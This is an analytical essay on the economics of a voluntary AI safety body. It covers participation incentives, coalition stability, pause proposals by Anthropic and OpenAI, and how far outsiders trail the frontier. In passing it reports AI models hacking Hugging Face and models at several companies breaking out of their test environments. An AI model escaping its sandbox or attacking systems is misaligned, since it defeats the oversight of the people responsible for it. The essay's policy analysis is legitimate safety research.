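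thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. If all of that growth came from new models, and every model had arrived six weeks later, revenue would have been about 16% lower, a loss of roughly $2.6 billion in the quarter. This is a crude upper estimate, since some growth comes from customers who are still discovering the older models.

Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but *Same Song, New Ticker* does not credit the whole rise to the announcement, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The essay's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company is the only source for both the original and the new date. If the original date was never firm, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks.

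Anthropic's earlier delays were longer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In 2026 it held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

OpenAI also paused some training after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. In September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

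No safety body ordered any of these delays. A rule requiring a six-week wait would be the smallest burden on the developers that least need it, because they would have waited that long anyway. A developer that would otherwise have gone straight ahead would lose the full six weeks.

### Audits, disclosure and legal exposure

Audits take up staff time, but a large developer can spare it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Their combined time was less than one person's working year, not counting the time of the Anthropic employees who helped them. Anthropic has also said it is giving six METR staff access much like that of its own employees.

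Regular duties would add to this. According to The Decoder, rules proposed by Anthropic would require a developer to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The expense would be negligible for a company with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue, but it might be noticeable for a newcomer with a few dozen staff.

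Fixing what an audit finds costs more than the audit. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, about 2% of its workforce, to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research. Because Anthropic already presents itself as cautious, these figures probably overstate what joining would add to its own costs, and they may understate what joining would add to the costs of a less careful developer.

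Disclosure is a harder problem, because evidence about safety can also help a competitor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had invited the evaluators in and publicly favours such access, so its refusal to publish suggests that it takes this risk seriously. A body could reduce the risk by letting inspectors see everything and publish little, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions. If members publish their safety research instead, a developer outside the body can read it and contribute nothing in return.

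Membership also creates legal risk. American consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving customers, and securities law lets investors sue over important false statements. A developer that advertised its membership while skipping the required tests might face a claim under either. An outsider that never promised to run the tests has made no such false statement. A member's audit reports might also help someone suing it, by showing that it knew about a danger.

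The risk of a lawsuit helps a safety body by making developers' promises more believable. Even *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had told investors so in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But the same risk gives developers a reason to sign only vague promises, which are hard to break.

Staying out does not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm its models cause. Anthropic warned investors that it could be sued over such harm and might not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An outsider that skipped the tests would face the same kind of claim and might have a weaker defence.

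### How much is it worth to be first?

Worley assumes that the winner takes the whole market. Askell and colleagues point out that a leader can keep its innovations secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers first. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the regulations are clearer. The race may also have no end, in which case companies are competing only for a temporary lead.

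In 2026, a developer that fell behind seemed able to keep selling and catch up, whereas the loser in Worley's example sells nothing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), in September Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum that OpenAI had gained with GPT-6 Astra. By the time Anthropic published its prospectus in late October, thezvi thought that its Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45% even in the quarter when it struggled against OpenAI.

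The gain from racing depends heavily on how much of the market a lone racer captures. Suppose it gets a share *s* of the $4 trillion market and the cooperator gets the rest. In trillions of dollars, the racer makes 4*s* − 1 and the cooperator makes 4(1 − *s*) − 1. Racing then earns 4*s* − 2 more than cooperating, whatever the rival does. If *s* is 100%, the gain is Worley's $2 trillion. If *s* is 60%, it is only $0.4 trillion, and a much smaller membership benefit would make joining worthwhile.

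AI that speeds up AI research could push *s* back towards 100%, because a developer with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this speed-up. AI already does some of this research. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, though people remained central to the work. A developer that expects AI to take over the rest soon has a strong reason to avoid any rule that might make it lose the lead.

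### The racer's own exposure to disaster

In the calculations so far, racing carries no risk for the racer. Now suppose that racing causes a disaster with probability *p*, and that the racer then loses *L* trillion dollars instead of making a profit.

A lone racer makes 3 with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*. On average it makes 3(1 − *p*) − *pL*, which equals 3 − *p*(3 + *L*). Two cooperators make 1 each. Racing therefore beats joint restraint only when

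*p* < 2/(3 + *L*)

This is the participation condition with Worley's numbers. Joining removes a disaster risk of *p*. In a disaster, the racer would lose *L* as well as the 3 it would have made. Joining also means giving up a chance of being first, which is worth 2.

If the racer takes only a share *s* of the market, the threshold becomes (4*s* − 2)/(4*s* − 1 + *L*). The table shows how likely a disaster must be for a lone racer to do better by holding back.

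| Loss in a disaster (*L*) | Racer takes the whole market | Racer takes 60% of it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50% | 17% |
| $10 trillion | 15% | 3.5% |
| $100 trillion | 2% | 0.4% |

A company that cares only about money would accept a high risk of disaster because it cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $2 trillion and could win the whole market, it would race at any risk below 40%. In a $100 trillion disaster, other people would bear the remaining $98 trillion. Extinction is different because the owners and executives would die too, and few of them would accept a 40% chance of that for any sum of money.

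The threshold is higher if the rival is already racing. Suppose each racer independently causes a disaster with probability *p*. Two racers avoid disaster with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and one racer with probability 1 − *p*. A company that holds back now loses $1 trillion even if nothing goes wrong, and its rival could still cause a disaster. On average, racing pays more than holding back whenever *p* is below 2/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the loss from a disaster in trillions of dollars. For a loss of $10 trillion, that threshold is 18%.

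Between 15% and 18%, each company would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and would otherwise race. A voluntary body could succeed in this range without penalties, just by showing each company what the other was doing. The range is narrow in this example, but it widens if the dangers from the two racers overlap, because a second racer then adds less risk.

Anthropic's public position resembles that of a company in this range. As thezvi reads its prospectus, Anthropic believes pacing has to happen across the industry. But the company took the six-week delay alone, so its restraint doesn't depend entirely on its rivals.

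A smaller disaster could also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI might damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Members therefore have good reason to care what an outsider does.

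### Developers that judge the danger differently

Nobody knows *p*, so each developer acts on its own estimate. Suppose two developers could each win the whole market and would each lose $10 trillion in a disaster. One puts *p* at 5% and expects to make $2.35 trillion on average by racing alone, so it stays out. The other puts *p* at 25% and expects to lose $0.25 trillion by racing, so it joins as long as it trusts its rival to hold back. Among otherwise similar developers, the one that stays out will be the one with the lowest estimate of *p*, whether or not that estimate is right.

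Real estimates vary at least this much. Wang and Soni report that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Naam thinks the forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts.

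These estimates cover AI as a whole, so none of them is a value for *p*, the danger that one racer adds. Even so, a developer that put *p* at 10% would need to expect a loss of more than $17 trillion before holding back paid better than racing for the whole market. Being as worried as Hubinger would not be enough to make a developer join if it considered only its own money.

Developers may also agree on *p* but disagree about *L*. A developer that counts harm to the public will use a far larger *L* than one that counts only its own losses. A military laboratory might also count defeat by a foreign rival as a disaster, which would make holding back look dangerous as well.

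Better evidence could bring the estimates of *p* closer together, but developers have reasons not to disclose it. The material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment was the evidence METR had relied on most for its conclusions about risk, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. A sceptical developer outside the company cannot check those conclusions, so it has little reason to change its mind.

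## How many developers would join by free choice?

In the standard economic model of voluntary agreements, at most three identical parties join by free choice, whether there are ten or a hundred in total. This limit can't be derived from the participation condition alone, because that condition describes one developer's decision with the others' choices held fixed. In a group, each developer that joins makes staying outside more attractive to the rest, since outsiders benefit from the added safety without contributing to it.

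### Stable coalitions, from cartels to treaties

Economists first studied this problem in price cartels. A cartel raises the price of its product by making less of it. A firm outside the cartel can sell as much as it likes at the higher price, so it may earn more than the members do. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) explains how a cartel could survive despite this. When a member leaves and stops holding back its output, the price falls. A firm deciding whether to leave should therefore compare its profit as a member with its profit outside a smaller, weaker cartel.

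Based on that comparison, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) apply the same tests to pollution treaties. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while every country enjoys the cleaner air. No world government can make a country sign, so a treaty lasts only if membership is in its members' own interest. A voluntary AI safety body is in much the same position, with danger in place of emissions and restraint in place of cuts.

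### Ten identical developers

Suppose *N* identical developers each choose how much restraint to exercise, measured, say, in weeks of delay. Each unit of restraint by any developer makes a disaster less likely and is worth *b* to every developer. A developer that exercises *x* units loses *cx*²/2, so it loses little from the first week of delay and more from each further week.

A developer on its own adds restraint until the next unit would cost more than the *b* it brings. The next unit costs *cx*, so the developer stops at *x* = *b*/*c*. Members of a coalition of *k* developers count the benefit to all *k* of them, so each member goes on to *kb*/*c*. The *k* members and *N* − *k* outsiders together exercise

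(*k*² + *N* − *k*) × *b*/*c*

units of restraint. Everyone receives *b* for each of those units. A member pays *k*²/2 for its own share and an outsider pays only 1/2, both in units of *b*²/*c*. In the same units, then:

- a member earns *k*²/2 + *N* − *k*
- an outsider earns *k*² + *N* − *k* − 1/2

The table gives the results for ten developers. With no agreement, each earns 9.5.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn |
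|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 51.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Each developer gets more than five times as much when all ten join as when there is no agreement. But a developer that leaves the full group while the other nine stay in gets 81.5 instead of 50. In any group of four or more, a member always gets more by leaving.

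The limit is three because a member of any larger group does better by leaving. When one member leaves a group of *k*, its own restraint falls from *k* units to 1. The other *k* − 1 members each have one fewer partner to care about, so they each cut back by one unit. Total restraint falls by 2(*k* − 1), and the leaver loses 2(*k* − 1) in safety. It gains (*k*² − 1)/2, or (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/2, from restraining itself less. The gain is larger than the loss when (*k* + 1)/2 is more than 2, which means when *k* is more than 3.

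A member of a group of three is indifferent between staying and leaving, and an outsider's payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14 if it joined. If indifferent developers join, three is the only stable size. The condition for stability does not depend on *N*.

A group of three raises the combined payoff of all ten developers from 95 to 143. Full membership would raise it to 500, so the group captures only about 12% of the possible gain. With a hundred developers, a group of three would capture about 0.1%. Barrett also found other cost and benefit curves that allow large treaties, but mostly where cooperation had little to add.

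It is a coincidence that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also number three. The calculation treats all ten developers as interchangeable, and these three are far from average.

### All or nothing

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only once a stated number of parties have joined. If the ten developers set that number at ten, a developer that refuses to join stops the agreement from taking effect and gets 9.5, rather than the 50 it would get by joining. It can no longer free-ride on the others' restraint, so all ten should join.

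If one developer refuses anyway, the clause requires the other nine to go back to 9.5 each. But if they ignore the clause and form a group of nine, they get 41.5 each. Dissolving the agreement to punish the tenth would therefore leave each of them 32 worse off. The tenth can work this out too, so it refuses, expects the others to go ahead, and gets 81.5. Game theorists would say that the threat to dissolve is not credible, because the nine would not want to carry it out once the tenth had refused.

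Setting the minimum at nine members doesn't help much. Nine developers would then have good reason to join, but each would rather be the one that stays out. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar threshold. To take effect, it had to be ratified by 55 countries, including industrial countries that had produced 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States refused to ratify it in 2001, but enough other countries did for it to take effect in 2005.

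A stronger contract between the nine would not make their threat credible, since the same nine could agree to cancel it. Someone outside the group would need the power to block an agreement that left out the tenth. For example, American antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on a joint pause, so the nine might need the government's permission. If the government permitted only an agreement that covered all ten, the nine could not lawfully agree to pause without the tenth.

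Reputation could also help. A body that expects new developers to reach the frontier every year might accept the loss of 32 once to show the next newcomer that it will do what it says. But developers that think the next year or two will decide everything would find that loss hard to accept.

The table assumes that when one member leaves, the others stay. But each of the nine would then earn 65.5 by leaving and only 41.5 by staying, so a second departure is likely, and the nine might break up without intending to. A developer that expects this should consider how many members would leave before the departures stopped.

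We can find which group sizes hold together by working up from three. A group of four shrinks to three. If a developer leaves a group of five, another follows, and the first ends up outside a group of three with 15.5. That is less than the 17.5 it would get by staying, so a group of five holds together. Groups of six and seven shrink to five. A developer that leaves a group of eight would end up outside a group of five with 29.5 instead of 34, so eight also holds together. Ten does not, because the departures would stop at eight and the first developer to leave would get 65.5.

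Developers that think this far ahead could therefore sustain a body of eight, which captures about three-quarters of the possible gain. This assumes that every developer predicts all the others correctly and that developers that leave never return. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly among AI companies, but the limit of three is still too pessimistic if one resignation would set off several more.

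The clause is more useful against the fear of being the only one to stop. If nobody has to slow down until all ten have signed, a developer risks nothing by signing first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, but its request had no such clause. No developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

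### Where AI departs from the model

Real developers differ greatly in how much danger they create. If three of them are responsible for most of it, a body made up of those three does far more good than a body of three average developers, and a body of nine that lacks the leader may do very little. The share of frontier development that a body covers is therefore a better measure of its success than the number of its members.

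Inequality can also reduce the number of parties that have to agree. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. That assumption is risky, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July.

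The second difference is the prize for being first. An outsider in the treaty model benefits from the members' restraint but takes nothing from them, whereas an AI developer that races ahead also takes their customers. Suppose a lone outsider takes business worth *W* from the other nine, in equal shares. It earns 81.5 + *W*, and each member earns 41.5 − *W*/9. If *W* is 90, each member still earns 31.5 by carrying on, so the members carry on, and the outsider earns 171.5, more than twice the 81.5 it would earn without taking their business.

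If *W* is above 288, however, the members do better if they give up and race. Their threat to dissolve is then credible, and the tenth developer gets 50 if it joins and 9.5 if it stays out. So a moderate prize makes the free-rider problem worse, but an enormous one could make an all-or-nothing clause work. The members could also cut back only partway, which would weaken the threat again.

New evidence of greater danger to the racer itself would make each developer more careful, but it would not bring a fourth member into the group, at least if the danger grows smoothly. Doubling *b*, the value of each unit of restraint, makes every payoff in the table four times as large, so every comparison between payoffs stays the same.

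The result changes if one careless developer can cause the disaster by itself. Suppose safety depends only on the least restrained developer, and each developer's benefit is ten times that developer's level of restraint. A developer that leaves the group and drops to one unit then gets 9.5, compared with 81.5 in the earlier case. Full membership holds without any clause, because a developer that leaves can no longer benefit from the others' restraint. But this requires each developer to believe that its own carelessness could cause the disaster, and one with a low estimate of the danger may not.

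According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute separates some of these cases for two players. It varies the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one of the four resulting situations both pause, and in another both race. In a third, called Trust, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will race. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the player behind races to catch up.

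Inspections and an all-or-nothing clause could solve Trust, where each side only needs reassurance. They would not solve Subversion, because the laggard prefers to race even when it knows the leader has stopped. According to the preprint, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful.

### Anthropic's offer to slow down

In 2026 several developers said they would accept more restraint if others did too. An offer like this is a minimum-participation clause written by one party, and its value depends on which other developers must accept restraint before it takes effect.

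On 4 June, Anthropic published the clearest statement of a developer's willingness to slow down, *When AI builds itself*. According to Quartz (2026), co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wrote the essay. It warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow its work or stop for a while, provided that other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same.

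The offer to pause does not bind even Anthropic until several well-resourced developers in more than one country stop under the same conditions and each can check on the others. Felstead reports that Anthropic also accepted that a credible pause needs terms for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic did not supply those terms, or say how many developers would be enough or whether one refusal would release everybody else.

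Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* shows what the missing terms might look like. In this earlier scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met defined safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. Only the legal requirement applies to developers that have not agreed to anything.

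Critics doubted that Anthropic meant its offer. AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. The offer is weak evidence of intent, since Anthropic gives up nothing until others accept. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues more broadly that every state and company would have a strong incentive to defect and that nobody could enforce a pause against a powerful government.

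The treaty model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay, which no rival had to match, is consistent with the condition. In the model, a developer with no partners still exercises one unit of restraint for its own sake, while each member of a full group of ten exercises ten. A developer could therefore delay briefly on its own and much longer as part of a group.

It is less clear what Anthropic would do if everyone accepted. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties took part. If the answer is no, full participation would bring only a slowdown or a temporary pause.

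### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the letter binds nobody. The US government would first have to act on the request, and companies and other countries would then have to agree to use any resulting tools.

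The signatures are also a poor guide to which companies would take part. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, but SpaceX, which owns xAI, notably did not.

The letter's signatories disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic. The letter is good evidence that many insiders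 want the option of an agreement, but much weaker evidence of how many companies would join one.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in September whose three steps need very different numbers of participants.

One company can take the first step alone, even if the free-rider problem remains unsolved. It gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI did so later. thezvi complains that the evaluators have not received the full access promised. That access would provide the verification that any larger agreement needs.

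The second step requires the frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some measures would also need their governments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes one possible agreement, under which a model that shows a specified dangerous capability must pass specified safety checks before its developer continues. The companies might also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.

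The third step needs governments, including authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The lower levels should be easier to reach because each side would give up less. Amodei does not require the steps to happen strictly in order.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, but none named a rate of progress they would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thought government support was most clearly needed for international coordination.

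Amodei already doubted that free choice would be enough. The September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, calls regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". By November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei was arguing that a single company's failure to comply could endanger the public. Amodei also described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them if nobody follows.

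### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

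The proposal names no required participants and no date. It is meant to let developers be careful without falling behind, so in practice it would need to include every developer close enough to the frontier to overtake a careful one. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI attaches no such condition to one part, its statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. It asks every frontier developer to say the same. In September, it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether rivals were following comparable standards.

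The missing number matters for the shared limits. An all-or-nothing clause gives a developer a reason to sign, because its refusal would stop the agreement. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer considering staying out cannot tell whether the others would abandon the limits or keep them without it. If it expects them to keep the limits, it has the same reason to refuse as the tenth developer in the model.

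## Can one outsider undo the caution of everyone else?

One careless outsider can cancel the caution of nine other developers or make only a modest difference. This depends mainly on how the dangers from separate developers combine and how close the outsider is to the frontier.

### How risk adds up

Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has a 1% chance. These numbers are invented only to illustrate the arithmetic.

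If ten careless developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, so the total risk is 65%. If nine of them join a safety body and each cut their risk to 1%, the total falls to 18%. The outsider is now slightly more dangerous than the nine members combined, but the nine have still removed most of the original risk. If the outsider joins too and becomes as careful, the total falls to 10%.

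Now suppose that only the first developer to build AGI matters, perhaps because its system is powerful enough to stop anyone from building another. If the outsider's chance of being first is *w*, the risk is 1% + 9% × *w*. If the outsider has the same one-in-ten chance as each member, the risk is 1.9%. If the rules slow the members so much that the outsider's chance rises to six in ten, the risk is 6.4%.

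Developers could also all make the same mistake. Suppose they share a training method that has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the same careful testing would find the flaw nine times in ten. Careless developers would then all succeed or all fail, so one careless developer creates as much risk as ten.

| How risk adds up | All ten careless | Nine careful, one outsider | All ten careful | Share of the possible reduction that the nine achieve |
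|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | 18% | 10% | 85% |
| Only the first matters; outsider wins 1 time in 10 | 10% | 1.9% | 1% | 90% |
| Only the first matters; outsider wins 6 times in 10 | 10% | 6.4% | 1% | 40% |
| Shared flaw | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Real dangers mix these cases. Models at several companies have already broken out of their test environments, so the danger of a breakout looks fairly close to the independent case. Who develops AGI first matters most to people who expect it to give its owner decisive power over everyone else.

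### The unilateralist's curse

Even a well-meaning outsider can do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each start a given project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. A harmful project goes ahead if even one agent wrongly thinks it is worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic agent, and the larger the group, the more that agent tends to overestimate the project's value.

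If each of *N* agents independently has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With ten developers and a 5% probability each, the chance is about 40%. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a project has a true value of −1, and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the value to be positive, and with four agents the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

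Their clearest historical case is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but in 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

A safety body could reduce this problem considerably. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, demand a higher estimated value before acting, or defer to a majority vote. If nine of the ten developers act on a majority vote among themselves, and their errors are independent, the nine will almost never go ahead wrongly. The total chance of a mistake then falls from 40% to about 5%, nearly all of it from the outsider.

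But that assumes the outsider is an average developer, whereas one that stays out probably thinks the danger is low. If the outsider is always the most optimistic of the ten, its judgement would have decided the matter even without the agreement, which would restrain only developers that would have held back anyway. The chance of a mistake therefore stays at 40%.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause that takes effect only if everyone joins. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a worthwhile pause, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

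The 40% figure is probably too high for AI in one respect, because it assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they will often be wrong together. But the model also leaves out the reward for being first, which makes developers more willing to go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history might not have gone better if people had always deferred to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats this admission as a serious weakness in the argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may simply be better at remembering the cases where defying the group turned out well. The historical record is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since it contains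 only mistakes that humanity survived.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose how careless to be, which we have treated as fixed so far. Each developer has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

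A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning each picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others are doing.

The logic is easiest to see when all developers know each other's skill. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it can expect about *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To prevent this, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is large enough, so in this model its precautions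 grow in proportion to its lead until they reach that maximum.

The table shows the risk of disaster, in percent, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* set to 2. At that value, the range of skill is twice the most that a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
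|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them usually makes the race more dangerous. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. If the importance of skill (*μ*) is 4 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be unskilled when there are five teams.

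Information is also dangerous in the model. Teams that know nothing about their position all choose the same moderate level of safety, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This is a problem for a safety body, because its inspectors would learn how far each member has got. It might do better to publish whether members follow the rules but keep their capabilities confidential, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

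The model has no safety body, but we can add one by treating nine of ten teams as a single team with the best skill among them. When *μ* is 2, enmity is 1, and everyone's skill is public, ten separate teams would run a risk of 82%. A united nine facing one outsider would run a risk of 33%, and a united ten would run none. About 25 of those 33 percentage points come from the members' own AI, because they cut their precautions to stay ahead, and the other 8 come from the outsider's AI. So if the members respond as the model assumes, the outsider does most of its damage by making them less cautious.

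### How far behind are the likely outsiders?

The leading American developers' best models are very close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Epoch equated a gap of 8 points with about four months, so Meta was roughly two months behind OpenAI. Even that gap is uncertain, because the margins of error are wider than the differences between the scores.

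If Meta stays out of the planned safety body, at least one outsider will be based in California, although public debate about outsiders focuses mostly on China.

Chinese developers are further behind. They also make most of the best open-weight models, so estimates of the "Chinese gap" and the "open-weight gap" largely measure the same companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates made over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap in hacking ability, and the institute's American counterpart, CAISI, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a broader range of skills. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a more recent forecast.

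| Source and date | What it covers | Gap behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
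| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models, general ability | Up to 9 months |

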